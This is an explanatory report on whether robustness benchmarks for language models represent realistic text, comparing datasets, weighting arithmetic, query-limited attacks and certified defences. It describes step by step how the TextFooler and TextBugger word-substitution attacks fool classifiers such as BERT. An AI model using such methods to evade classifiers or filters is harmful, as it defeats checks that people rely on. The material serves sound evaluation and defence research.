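# How well benchmark datasets represent realistic text when they test the robustness of language models

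## What a robustness test measures, and what it means for its data to be representative

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of texts with a task and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat it as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In a benchmark of film reviews, for example, the task is to label each review positive or negative, the metric is the share of correct labels, and the phenomenon is the ability to tell what a writer thinks of something. The score matters mainly because people take it as evidence about other text, such as next year's reviews or a company's customer emails. That other text is the target text, and a benchmark is representative of it to the extent that the two match in the features that affect how well models do.

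A robustness test checks whether a model still works when its input changes in ways that should not make it fail. The result depends on both the model and the particular set of texts used in the test.

### Three measurements under one name

Researchers use the word "robustness" for at least three different measurements.

One kind of robustness is resistance to adversarial attack. To test it, a program searches for small edits to a text, typically replacing words with near-synonyms, that change the model's answer but not the correct answer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly answered inputs for which the search finds such edits.

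Robustness tests can also measure performance on out-of-domain data, meaning text that comes from a different source than the training data but isn't designed to trick the model. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) trained ESIM, then a leading model, on sentence pairs from five genres of English. It scored 72.3% on new pairs from those genres and 72.1% on pairs from five genres it had never seen, which looks very robust. But the same model scored only 60.7% on pairs built from photo captions, even though captions are easier material, since ESIM scored 86.7% on them when it was trained on captions. Even within this one paper, how robust the model looks depends on which new source it is tested on.

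The last is output consistency. The tester words each question in several ways and calculates the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer every time. Bean and colleagues note that human exams seldom repeat a question in different words, whereas minor variations in a prompt can change a language model's answer.

The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) uses one formula for both attacks and out-of-domain tests. A model f learns from examples drawn from a distribution D. The tester draws pairs (x′, y′) of a text and its correct label from a different distribution D′, and robust accuracy is the probability that f(x′) = y′. D′ occurs naturally in an out-of-domain test, while in an attack someone constructs it by perturbing texts from D. Output consistency does not fit the formula, because it compares the model's answers with each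 other, not with y′.

A model can do perfectly on two of these measurements and no better than chance on a third. For example, a model that answers "positive" to every review has perfect output consistency and an attack success rate of zero, because no edit can change its answer on the reviews it gets right. On a balanced out-of-domain test, it scores 50%. Real models are less extreme, but the survey cites work on image recognition in which robustness to synthetic changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The survey described the question as underexplored for text.

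### Six standard datasets and their lengths

Six English datasets recur in robustness papers. Four are for classification and two are for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or is neutral to it.

- MR, or Movie Reviews, holds 10,662 snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, print a sentence of this sort, which praises "A gorgeous, high-spirited musical from India".
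- SST-2 is the two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for which annotators relabelled the MR snippets. "There are slow and repetitive parts", one reviewer concedes, "but it has just enough spice to keep it interesting."
- AG News pairs the headline of a news story with its short description, for sorting into world, sports, business or science and technology. An item might be a headline about an interest-rate decision plus a sentence of detail.
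- IMDB holds 50,000 whole film reviews, positive or negative. A typical one might go through the plot and the cast before the verdict.
- SNLI takes its premises from photo captions. From "A soccer game with multiple males playing" it follows that "Some men are playing a sport".
- MNLI, also called MultiNLI, is the ten-genre collection of Williams and colleagues. One premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and its hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" (neutral).

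*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the main lengths in the table for MR, AG News, IMDB and the MNLI hypotheses. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) is the source for SST-2. The other main lengths come from the papers that introduced the datasets.

| Dataset | One test item | Average words | Other averages in print |
|---|---|---|---|
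| MR | a snippet, usually one sentence | 20 | 21.6 |
| SST-2 | one sentence | 19 | 8; 9.4; 20 |
| AG News | headline and description | 43 | 44.1 |
| IMDB | a whole review | 215 | none |
| SNLI | premise and hypothesis | 14.1 and 8.3 | 8; 11 |
| MNLI | premise and hypothesis | 22.3 and about 11 | 11; 33.9 |

The average lengths in the SST-2 row differ because the training split many researchers use contains phrases as well as whole sentences. Zhao and Mao (2022), in *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, give an average of 8 words, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, give 9.4, and Wang, Bao and colleagues give 20. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, had annotators label the sentences and all 215,154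 phrases inside them. Without the neutral sentences, their data has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. Many researchers use a later version of the data from the benchmark collection GLUE. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists that version's splits as 67,349, 872 and 1,821. The validation and test splits match the original counts, but the training split is almost ten times as large as the original, too large to consist only of sentences.

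Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) write in *GLUE* that they use only sentence-level labels, but that cannot be right for the training data. A page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists 76,961 two-way labels with phrases included and 6,920 without them. In a 2014 footnote, Kim had already described the practice of training on phrases and sentences but scoring on sentences only.

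The averages of 8 and 9.4 words mostly reflect sentence fragments. The 872 validation sentences make up only about 1% of the 68,000 items behind Gupta and colleagues' figure, so they hardly affect it. (The remaining difference between 8 and 9.4 is probably due to how each paper split text into words.) Yet both papers ran their attacks on those 872 whole sentences, which are more than twice as long as their tables suggest. The 8-word average describes the training data, so it doesn't show that SST-2 is too short for a robustness test. The sentences they attacked are still short, though. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports that the longest sentence in the whole dataset has 53 words.

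The lengths in the NLI rows differ because the papers measure them differently. Jin and colleagues' 8 and 11 match the hypothesis alone, while Gupta and colleagues add the premise and hypothesis to get 33.9. Zhao and Mao's 11 for SNLI fits the mean of the two sentence lengths. The hypothesis length is often the relevant one for attacks. Wang, Bao and colleagues, for instance, edit only the hypothesis.

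Much of this brevity and plainness is deliberate. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) chose captions for SNLI partly because captions tend to be literal. They found that their writers kept hypotheses as short as they could, at around seven words. Williams and colleagues wanted more variety but still avoided genres too difficult for untrained annotators. Such choices are reasonable, because a model's answer can't be judged wrong if annotators cannot agree on the right one.

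### Length, simplicity and implicit expression

Critics of these datasets tend to call them "short and simple" in one breath. It helps to separate three features.

Length is a count of words or tokens. Simplicity is how little it takes to reach the right answer, so it depends on the task. A text is simple if one or two words on its surface are enough, and a rough test is whether a crude method already succeeds. Implicit expression is wording whose intended meaning the reader must infer because no word states it directly. A human reader generally has to mark it.

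Longer texts are not necessarily harder to classify. Socher and colleagues observed that classifiers which ignore word order do well on longer documents by relying on a few strong words like "awesome", while two-way accuracy on single sentences had not exceeded 80% for several years. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored 92.2% on IMDB and 85.8% on MR, though IMDB reviews are more than ten times as long. Two older types of model showed an even wider gap. All three scored 99.9% on a fake-news dataset whose texts average 885 words. IMDB also has nearly three times as many training examples as MR, so length may not explain the whole gap, but the longest texts were plainly not the hardest. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) adds that BERT tends to judge long reviews by only a few words.

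A text can also be short and indirect. "I kept checking my watch" is a damning comment on a film, yet none of its five words is negative. The lacto-vegetarian pair from MNLI is almost as short, and a reader has to know that lacto-vegetarians eat dairy products. One annotator labeled it "entailment", while the majority chose "neutral".

The construction of SST-2 may remove some sentences that only imply an opinion. In MR, each snippet's label reflects the overall opinion of the full review it came from. Socher and colleagues showed the sentences to readers without that context, and many could pass for neutral. SST-2 drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data. Some of these were surely neutral plot description, but others presumably carried an opinion the critic had only implied.

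Length can also help a model guess the label without reading the text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long, with a median of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. The paper also divided the test set into easy items, which a classifier could label correctly without seeing the premise, and hard items, which it could not. One NLI model scored 92.4% on the easy items and 69.4% on the hard ones, for 84.7% overall. Both groups consist of short captions, so matching length alone would not remove that 23-point difference.

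### The weighting identity

All this can be put into a small piece of arithmetic. Sort the texts into kinds, for example explicit and implicit reviews, and let g stand for a kind. Write w_g for the share of kind g in the benchmark and a_g for the model's accuracy on it. The benchmark score is then a weighted average:

S_bench = Σ w_g a_g

The target text contains the same kinds in different shares, v_g, and the model has accuracy b_g on target text of kind g:

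S_target = Σ v_g b_g

Subtract one from the other, and add and subtract Σ v_g a_g along the way:

S_target − S_bench = Σ (v_g − w_g) a_g + Σ v_g (b_g − a_g)

The first sum is the error from a wrong mix of texts. The second is the error from differences between benchmark and target texts of the same kind. Using the first sum alone means assuming that accuracy within each kind is the same on the benchmark and the target, so that b_g = a_g. This may not hold, because a kind such as "long review" covers both an enthusiastic film review and a two-page complaint about a boiler. Narrower kinds make the assumption more believable, but they leave fewer test items in each kind, which makes every a_g noisier.

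If the assumption holds and there are only two kinds, the gap is (v_1 − w_1)(a_1 − a_2). It is zero when the shares match or when the model does equally well on both kinds. A benchmark can therefore be very different from real text in some respect, such as its topics, without distorting the estimate, as long as accuracy does not vary with topic.

The ranking of two models depends less on the mix of text than their scores do. If model A beats model B on every kind of text, it beats B on any mix. The ranking can reverse only if each model is better on some kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that A gets 95% of explicit reviews and 60% of implicit ones right, while B gets 90% and 75%. A leads by 91.5% to 88.5% on a benchmark that is nine-tenths explicit, but B leads by 82.5% to 77.5% on target text that is half explicit. The models tie when explicit reviews make up three quarters of the text,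 because A's 5-point lead on them then cancels its 15-point deficit on the rest.

The same arithmetic applies to output consistency, with a consistency rate in place of a_g. The attack success rate is weighted differently because it counts only inputs that the model first answered correctly. Its weights are proportional to w_g a_g, so the attack success rates of two models with different accuracies are averages over different mixes of text, even on the same benchmark.

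MultiNLI has 2,000 test items for each of its ten genres. ESIM's accuracy ranged from 67.9% on magazine articles from *Slate* to 74.8% on government documents. If a tester's target text is a mix of these genres, reweighting the genre scores to match that mix must give an accuracy between these two numbers.

Reweighting doesn't help with kinds of text that the benchmark lacks. If w_g is zero, the benchmark has no items for measuring a_g, so v_g a_g could be anything from zero to v_g. If the missing kind makes up 30% of the target text, the target score is uncertain by 30 percentage points, and reweighting the other kinds does not reduce that uncertainty. The tester has to collect the missing texts. A tiny w_g is nearly as bad, because reweighting then magnifies the results of a handful of items.

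Long premises are nearly absent from MNLI, whose premises average 22 words, though the longest has 401. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) found that the accuracy of a model trained on MNLI declined sharply once premises went past 150 words. A model trained on longer reading-comprehension passages held up much better, although some of its advantage may come from the kind of passage rather than its length. Reweighting MNLI's ten genre scores could not have predicted the decline. SNLI also has gaps. Williams and colleagues complained that time, belief and modality (words like "should") were so rare in its captions that they were irrelevant to the score.

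A more basic difficulty is that v_g may not exist until someone chooses it. Wang, Singh and colleagues remark that NLI has "no natural input distribution". One could sample existing film reviews, but people write premise-hypothesis pairs only to test models. MultiNLI gives its ten genres equal shares, which is a reasonable convention, but one of those genres is the report of the 9/11 Commission, which surely makes up far less than a tenth of American English. A complaint that a dataset is "unrepresentative" is therefore incomplete until the critic names the target text.

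### Validity, and tests that need not be representative

Bean and colleagues borrow the term "construct validity" from psychologists, who faced these problems long before computer scientists did. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon of interest. If a spell-checker could pass a robustness test, the test has little construct validity as a measure of understanding.

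A test has content validity if its items represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon it measures. A sentiment test with no implied opinions does not meet this condition, and in the notation above its w_g for implicit text is zero.

Ecological validity is how relevant a test is to real-world settings. If a company wants to know how well a model will sort rambling complaint emails, a test on tidy single sentences is weak evidence, even if annotators labelled the sentences carefully.

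A test that lacks ecological validity can still be useful for diagnosis. GLUE includes a hand-made set of 1,100 NLI examples, tagged with the linguistic phenomena they contain. One example pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird" to check whether a model can handle a double negation. Such sentences are rare in ordinary prose. Wang, Singh and colleagues write that they do not expect results on this set to reflect overall performance, and offer it for error analysis and comparisons between models.

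*Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) shows that a test of this type can reveal changes that average accuracy hides. Training BERT on the treebank's phrases as well as its sentences raised its accuracy on the ordinary test, which has finer-grained labels than SST-2, from 53.0% to 55.1%. On a challenge set with labels for each difficulty, the same change made BERT much better at negation but worse at irony.

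Defenders of short, simple tests can make a similar argument. If swapping one word for a synonym changes a model's verdict on a plain 19-word sentence, the model has a fault, whether or not customers write such sentences. But the test can't show how often the fault will occur in the target text. Estimating that rate requires the shares v_g and accuracies measured on every kind of text that the target contains. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since the test may not include the kinds of text on which the model fails.

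## Word-substitution attacks on short and long reviews

MR and IMDB both test whether a model can tell if a reviewer liked a film, but an IMDB review is about ten times as long as an MR snippet. Comparing the two is therefore a convenient way to test whether length changes the outcome of an adversarial attack. Published results disagree, and the limits testers put on their attacks probably explain much of the disagreement.

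The classifiers tested were BERT, related models from 2019 and 2020, and some simpler networks, each trained for a single task, plus commercial services as they stood in 2018. Their scores don't show how current language models would perform, but the problems of test design would arise with any model.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, submits texts to a model and uses only the model's answer and its confidence in each label. It needs no access to the model's internals. It processes each text in four steps.

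1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Words whose deletion matters most go to the top of the list, and the program skips function words such as "the".
2. **Propose synonyms.** For the top word, it looks up as many as 50 neighbours in a vector space where synonyms lie close together.
3. **Filter them.** It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. A separate model then compares the whole text before and after the swap, and the program discards any candidate that pushes the similarity below a threshold.
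4. **Substitute.** If any surviving candidate changes the model's answer, the program takes the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it inserts the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

One MR snippet reads "the characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed three of its twelve words, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

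Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to decide which ones to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in MR but picked them at random, BERT classified 68.3% of the snippets correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

### Results by dataset

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test items from each dataset. They targeted BERT, a convolutional network (WordCNN) and a recurrent network (WordLSTM) for classification, and BERT, InferSent and ESIM for NLI.

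In a comparison with earlier attacks, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews while changing 5.1% of the words, and on 95.8% of SNLI items while changing 18.0%. These results don't by themselves show that long texts are easier to attack, because the IMDB results are for WordLSTM and the SNLI results are for InferSent, so the model and the task differ as well as the length. The table gives success rates for BERT, the only model attacked on every dataset, calculated from its accuracy before and after the attack.

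| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 96% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 89% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
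| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack's success rate against BERT is nearly the same on the short MR reviews and the long IMDB reviews. Against the two simpler networks, it is slightly higher on the long reviews, at 99.7% versus 96.2% for WordLSTM and 100% versus 96.4% for WordCNN. The fake-news articles are the longest texts and were the hardest to attack. Jin and colleagues explain that it was easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to do the reverse, which is a reason unrelated to length.

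Attacks on BERT change 16.7% of the words in MR snippets, or about 3 words per snippet, and 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 13 words per review. The longer IMDB reviews therefore look more fragile when measured by the percentage of words changed, but less fragile when measured by the number of edits.

### What a 10% budget allows

TextFooler has no cap on how many words it may change. Suppose a tester adds one and allows changes to 10% of the words. A 20-word review then permits 2 edits and a 215-word review permits 21. The number of ways to choose which words to edit is

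C(20, 2) = 190 for the short review, and

C(215, 21) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁸ for the long one.

Each chosen word also has several possible replacements. With five per word, the short review has 190 × 5² = 4,750 rewrites that use the full budget, and the long one has about 3 × 10⁴³. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* that, with no cap, a text of W words with T substitutes each has (T + 1)^W possible versions, because every word can either stay or take one of its substitutes.

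A long review may have 10⁴³ possible rewrites and a short one 4,750, but the larger number doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful, because TextFooler tests hardly any of them. It works down its list one word at a time without revisiting earlier words, and its number of queries grows roughly in line with the length of the text, from 166 on MR to 1,134 on IMDB.

A longer review may also contain more evidence to overturn. Imagine a classifier that simply adds up evidence word by word, so that the correct label leads by some margin M. If each substitution reduces the lead by d, the attack needs M/d edits. A budget of a share b of n words is enough when M/d ≤ bn, or equivalently when

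M/n ≤ bd.

In this simple model, a review's vulnerability depends on its lead per word. If a review repeats its complaint in every paragraph, its lead grows with its length, so the attacker gains no advantage from being allowed ten times as many edits in a review ten times as long. A review with 190 words on the plot and 25 on the verdict has a small lead per word, so it is easy to attack under a percentage budget.

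Jin and colleagues' averages suggest that IMDB is closer to the second case. Its reviews are almost eleven times as long as MR snippets, yet TextFooler changed only about four times as many words. A cap of 10% of words would therefore rule out many of the successful attacks on MR, where the average was 16.7%, and fewer of those on IMDB. A cap of five words, whatever the length, would rule out more of the attacks on IMDB, so the choice of cap can change which dataset looks more robust.

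The similarity filter has a comparable bias. The same threshold protects short reviews more than long ones, because swapping a few words alters a short text more. After the attack on BERT, the average similarity to the original was 0.65 on MR but 0.86 on IMDB. When Jin and colleagues removed the filter, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, but only from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB.

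*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a robustness benchmark that applies 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI but not IMDB. A word-level attack entered the benchmark only if it stayed under a 15% cap on changed words, also fooled two other models, and left a text to which at least four of five annotators gave the original label. About 90% of the attacks failed one of these checks. The cap allows two changes to a 19-word SST-2 sentence, fewer than TextFooler needed on the average MR snippet.

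The models did badly on the remaining examples. BERT's average score fell from 85.8 on GLUE to 33.7 on AdvGLUE, and even the best model, DeBERTa, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. AdvGLUE keeps attacks that had already fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a 2019 successor to BERT) and adds difficult handwritten cases, so these scores don't estimate how often a model fails on ordinary sentences. They also don't measure how models perform on whole reviews.

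### Long texts and limited queries

In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) examined length directly. The TextBugger attack first submits each sentence to the model separately to find the ones that best support its answer. Within those sentences, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does. It can then replace a word with a close neighbour or misspell it, for example by changing "foolish" to "fo0lish", so only some of its changes are word substitutions.

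Document length had little effect on TextBugger's success rate against the sentiment services of Google, IBM and Microsoft. But the longest documents tested had 200 words, fewer than the average IMDB review. The attack also shifted the confidence of Google's and IBM's services less on longer documents, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the attack was getting somewhat weaker.

They also attacked ten sentiment platforms with both MR and IMDB. Switching from MR's short reviews to IMDB's long ones barely changed the average success rate, which was 90% on MR and 89% on IMDB, but it changed the ranking of the platforms. Attacks on Mashape's service succeeded 95% of the time on MR but only 66% on IMDB, while the success rate against Facebook's fastText rose from 65.5% on MR to 85.4% on IMDB.

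Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, got a different result. They ran twelve attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another model of the same period, on six datasets. Several of the attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger among them, failed on texts of more than 1,000 words. Nine of the twelve succeeded less often on IMDB than on SST-2, and TextFooler's success rate was 94% on SST-2 and 51% on IMDB. (Human readers judged that about half of the altered texts had lost their original label, but this was true of both datasets, so it doesn't explain the gap.)

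A likely reason is that Asthana and colleagues allowed each attack at most 500 queries per text. TextFooler uses about one query per word just to rank the words, so on a 1,000-word text it would reach the limit before substituting any. Jin and colleagues' version needed 1,134 queries for the average IMDB review, more than twice the limit, and 166 for the average MR snippet. The limit would therefore stop many attacks on IMDB but few on SST-2. The results for DeepWordBug, which also ranks words before misspelling them, are consistent with this explanation. It succeeded on most texts of under 500 words and failed on those above 1,000.

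This is an inference that Asthana and colleagues did not check by rerunning the attacks with a higher limit. Their evidence on the longest texts is also thin, because it comes from a running total of successful attacks as length increases, which levels off anyway when few texts are that long. IMDB has the longest texts of their six datasets, with an average of 231 words.

Their IMDB classifiers also took only the first 128 tokens of each review as input, so on average about half the review had no effect on the answer. An attack that deletes words one by one would still use queries on words past that cutoff. In effect, the test covered only the openings of long reviews, which readers could not tell from the dataset's name.

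The choice of software may also affect whether long reviews appear easier to attack than short ones. Asthana and colleagues used two toolkits that each include a version of TextBugger. In one toolkit, its success rate was 68% on SST-2 and 57% on IMDB. In the other, it was 65% on SST-2 and 79% on IMDB. The two versions differ in their access to the model and in the edits they make, so results from only one would give a misleading picture of how length affects TextBugger.

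Maheshwary and colleagues showed more directly how much a query limit can distort a result. They designed an attack that ranks words using a separate model, without querying the target, and groups similar rewrites so that it tries only one from each group. They compared it with older attacks on the same texts, allowing the same substitutions. With unlimited queries, their attack fooled BERT on 96.4% of IMDB reviews, and PWWS, an older attack, fooled it on 97.5%. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the new attack succeeded on at least 200 more of the 500 test reviews than the best older method.

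BERT and the reviews were unchanged, so a tester using an older attack under that limit would have overestimated BERT's robustness. On the shorter Yelp reviews, the difference was at least 100 out of 500, as one would expect if the limit mainly protects long texts.

### Certified defences

When an attack fails, a longer search might still have succeeded. A certified defence avoids this problem by guaranteeing that no edit within a stated budget changes the model's answer. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) compared two such defences, both built around RoBERTa.

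The defences CERT-ED and RanMASK both make many randomly damaged copies of a text, classify each copy and take a vote. CERT-ED deletes each word with a fixed probability, for example 90%. RanMASK, the older method, replaces words with a blank marker, so the text keeps its length. RanMASK's guarantee covers only substitutions, while CERT-ED's also covers insertions and deletions.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what is left could equally have come from the original text. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the vote. At worst, the winning label loses that much and the runner-up gains as much. If the winner's original lead was m, the answer is safe as long as

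m > 2(1 − p^r).

With p = 0.9 and a lead of 80 percentage points, the guarantee covers 4 edits. Even a unanimous vote covers only 6. (In practice the program estimates the vote from 4,000 copies, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.)

The length of the text does not appear in this formula. At a 90% deletion rate, the median guarantee was 3 edits on AG News, or about 8% of a 38-word item. On IMDB it was 2 edits, less than 1% of a 231-word review. A 10% budget would allow the attacker 23 edits to that review, far more than the guarantee covers. Deleting 99% of the words raised the median guarantee on IMDB to 6 edits, but accuracy dropped to 68%.

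Huang and colleagues also divided each test set into four groups by length. The table shows accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews, with both defences set to 90%.

| Average words in group | No defence | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 94.7% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| 147 | 95.5% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| 216 | 94.2% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| 461 | 89.5% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

RanMASK is slightly ahead on the shortest reviews and more than 5 points behind on the longest. At a setting of 80%, it leads in the three shorter groups and trails in the longest. This is better evidence about length than a comparison between MR and IMDB because the task and the source of the reviews stay the same, although long reviews may differ from short ones in other ways.

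Either method can also give the larger guarantee. Huang and colleagues measure a guarantee's size by counting the altered texts it covers. In the shortest quarter of AG News, at the 90% setting, RanMASK's median guarantee covers over 100,000 times as many texts as CERT-ED's. In the longest quarter of IMDB, CERT-ED's covers over 10 million times as many as RanMASK's. A single extra guaranteed edit is enough to produce ratios this large.

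A researcher testing only on short news items could reasonably have chosen RanMASK, but testing only on long reviews would have led to CERT-ED. Huang and colleagues suggest that RanMASK benefits on short texts from preserving their length, which may carry information, and that its many blank markers may interfere with the classification of long texts. RoBERTa's 512-token input limit may also contribute, since CERT-ED shortens a long review until it fits and RanMASK does not. On the longest emails in a spam dataset, however, RanMASK was marginally ahead.

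The same paper also compares datasets whose texts are similar in length, averaging 231 words for IMDB, 228 for the spam dataset and 270 for LUN, a dataset of reliable and unreliable news. TextFooler reduced undefended RoBERTa's accuracy to 8% on IMDB, 36% on the spam dataset and 65% on LUN. The task made far more difference here than length did between MR and IMDB. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while signs of fake news tend to be spread through an article, so the lead per word in the earlier formula is probably larger for news.

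Time limits can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. This favours slower defences. CERT-ED answers queries about three times as fast as RanMASK, so an attacker can make more attempts against it in ten minutes. On SatNews, a set of satirical and real news articles averaging 385 words, every run of an attack called Clare timed out against both defences. Accuracy under attack therefore equalled accuracy without it, at 93.2% for CERT-ED and 91.2% for RanMASK, which looks like perfect robustness in a results table even though no run finished.

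None of these experiments includes a large language model that labels text from a prompt. TextFooler needs confidence scores to rank words, and such a model may return only a label. Cost is another obstacle, because every query sends the whole text again. At the query counts Jin and colleagues report for BERT, the model processes about 3,300 words in an attack on one MR snippet and about 244,000 in an attack on one IMDB review. Testers who pay by the token therefore have a strong reason to use short texts.

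## Out-of-domain test sets and a re-test of 101 common pairings

Unlike an attack, an out-of-domain test uses unaltered texts, so the result depends on which source the tester picks. By 2022 researchers commonly used a few pairings, such as MNLI for training and SNLI for testing, or SST-2 for training and IMDB for testing. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked whether such pairings could still reveal a weakness.

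They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 pairings of a training set with a test set. They then fine-tuned 19 models on each of the 13 training sets. The models came from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and OPT) and had between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All of the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are out of date, but the faults in the test sets remain.

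### Fourteen solved pairings

A pairing counts as solved here if at least one model scores above 90% in-domain and loses no more than 3 points out-of-domain, a margin that allows for random variation. Fourteen pairings met this standard. The table shows five of them, followed by five that did not. Each row gives the model that lost the least.

| Trained on | Tested on | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
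|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| SST-2 | Amazon reviews | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 91.4% | 91.1% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| IMDB | tweets | 89.1% | 81.3% |
| SNLI | DNLI (dialogue) | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | PAWS-QQP (scrambled questions) | 92.1% | 50.8% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia questions) | NewsQA | 91.3 | 66.5 |
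| SQuAD | RACE (school exams) | 93.8 | 57.1 |

(The two SQuAD rows use F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps the correct one.)

Suppose researchers test a new method for making models robust by training on SST-2 and testing on IMDB. The best model loses only 0.7 points on IMDB, so even a method that eliminated the loss would produce a gain well within the margin for chance. On Yelp, the model does better than on the SST-2 test set, so there is no loss to eliminate. In terms of the weighting identity, accuracy is about the same on both kinds of text, so no mix of the two can lower the score much. The pairing can still reveal robustness problems in a weaker model, but not in one this good.

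Tweets were hard for a model trained on film reviews, but probably not because they are short. In the solved pairings, moving from SST-2's 19-word sentences to IMDB reviews more than ten times as long led to a loss of 0.7 points, and moving from IMDB to SST-2 led to a loss of 0.3. Tweets are about as short as SST-2's sentences, yet the smallest loss on them was nearly 8 points.

Eight of the 14 solved pairings are between sets of reviews. The other six are for NLI and are less convincing. Only one, MNLI to SNLI, tests on a whole dataset. Two use the same third of HANS, a challenge set described below, and three use slices of GLUE's hand-made diagnostic set. The printed percentages suggest that these slices have only 20 to 28 items each. If so, one item is worth at least 3.6 points, which is more than the tolerance, and could decide whether a pairing passes.

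The 90% condition matters because a small gap alone doesn't always indicate robustness. One T5 model trained on NewsQA scored 22 on NewsQA and 88 on SQuAD. By the gap alone, it would be the most robust model in the study, though it had evidently failed to learn the task it was trained on.

No reading-comprehension pairing met the standard, and almost none of those for paraphrases and fact-checking did. Gupta and colleagues recommend the pairings that missed it for further work on robustness, along with DNLI for models trained on MNLI.

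### Challenge sets for sentiment and NLI

Some of the 101 pairings use a challenge set, which is built to probe a known or suspected weakness. For these pairings, Gupta and colleagues considered only models that scored at least 85% in-domain, reasoning that nobody would deploy a worse one.

Sentiment classifiers passed their main test, the IMDB contrast set, in which experts made small edits to reviews to reverse the verdict. The best model scored 95.7% on the edited reviews, only 0.3 points below its in-domain accuracy. The best score on the unedited originals was 99.6%, so the edits made the reviews somewhat harder to classify. On a second set of edited IMDB reviews, the best model scored 94.5%.

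NLI models failed many of their challenge sets, including most of the two best known.

**HANS** tests whether a model answers "entailment" just because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In the lexical-overlap part, for example, the premise "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" contains every word in the hypothesis "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not imply it. In the subsequence part, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the constituent part, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

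**ANLI** is adversarial in a different way, because people wrote its hypotheses to fool a model. The hypotheses are about passages mostly from Wikipedia. The builders added the hypotheses that fooled the model to the training data, retrained it and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. There are three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%.

The table compares the best result from models trained on the usual datasets with the result from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on WANLI. GPT-3 generated WANLI's examples by imitating difficult patterns in MNLI, and people then revised and labelled them.

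| Challenge set | Best usual model | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5% | 58.9% |
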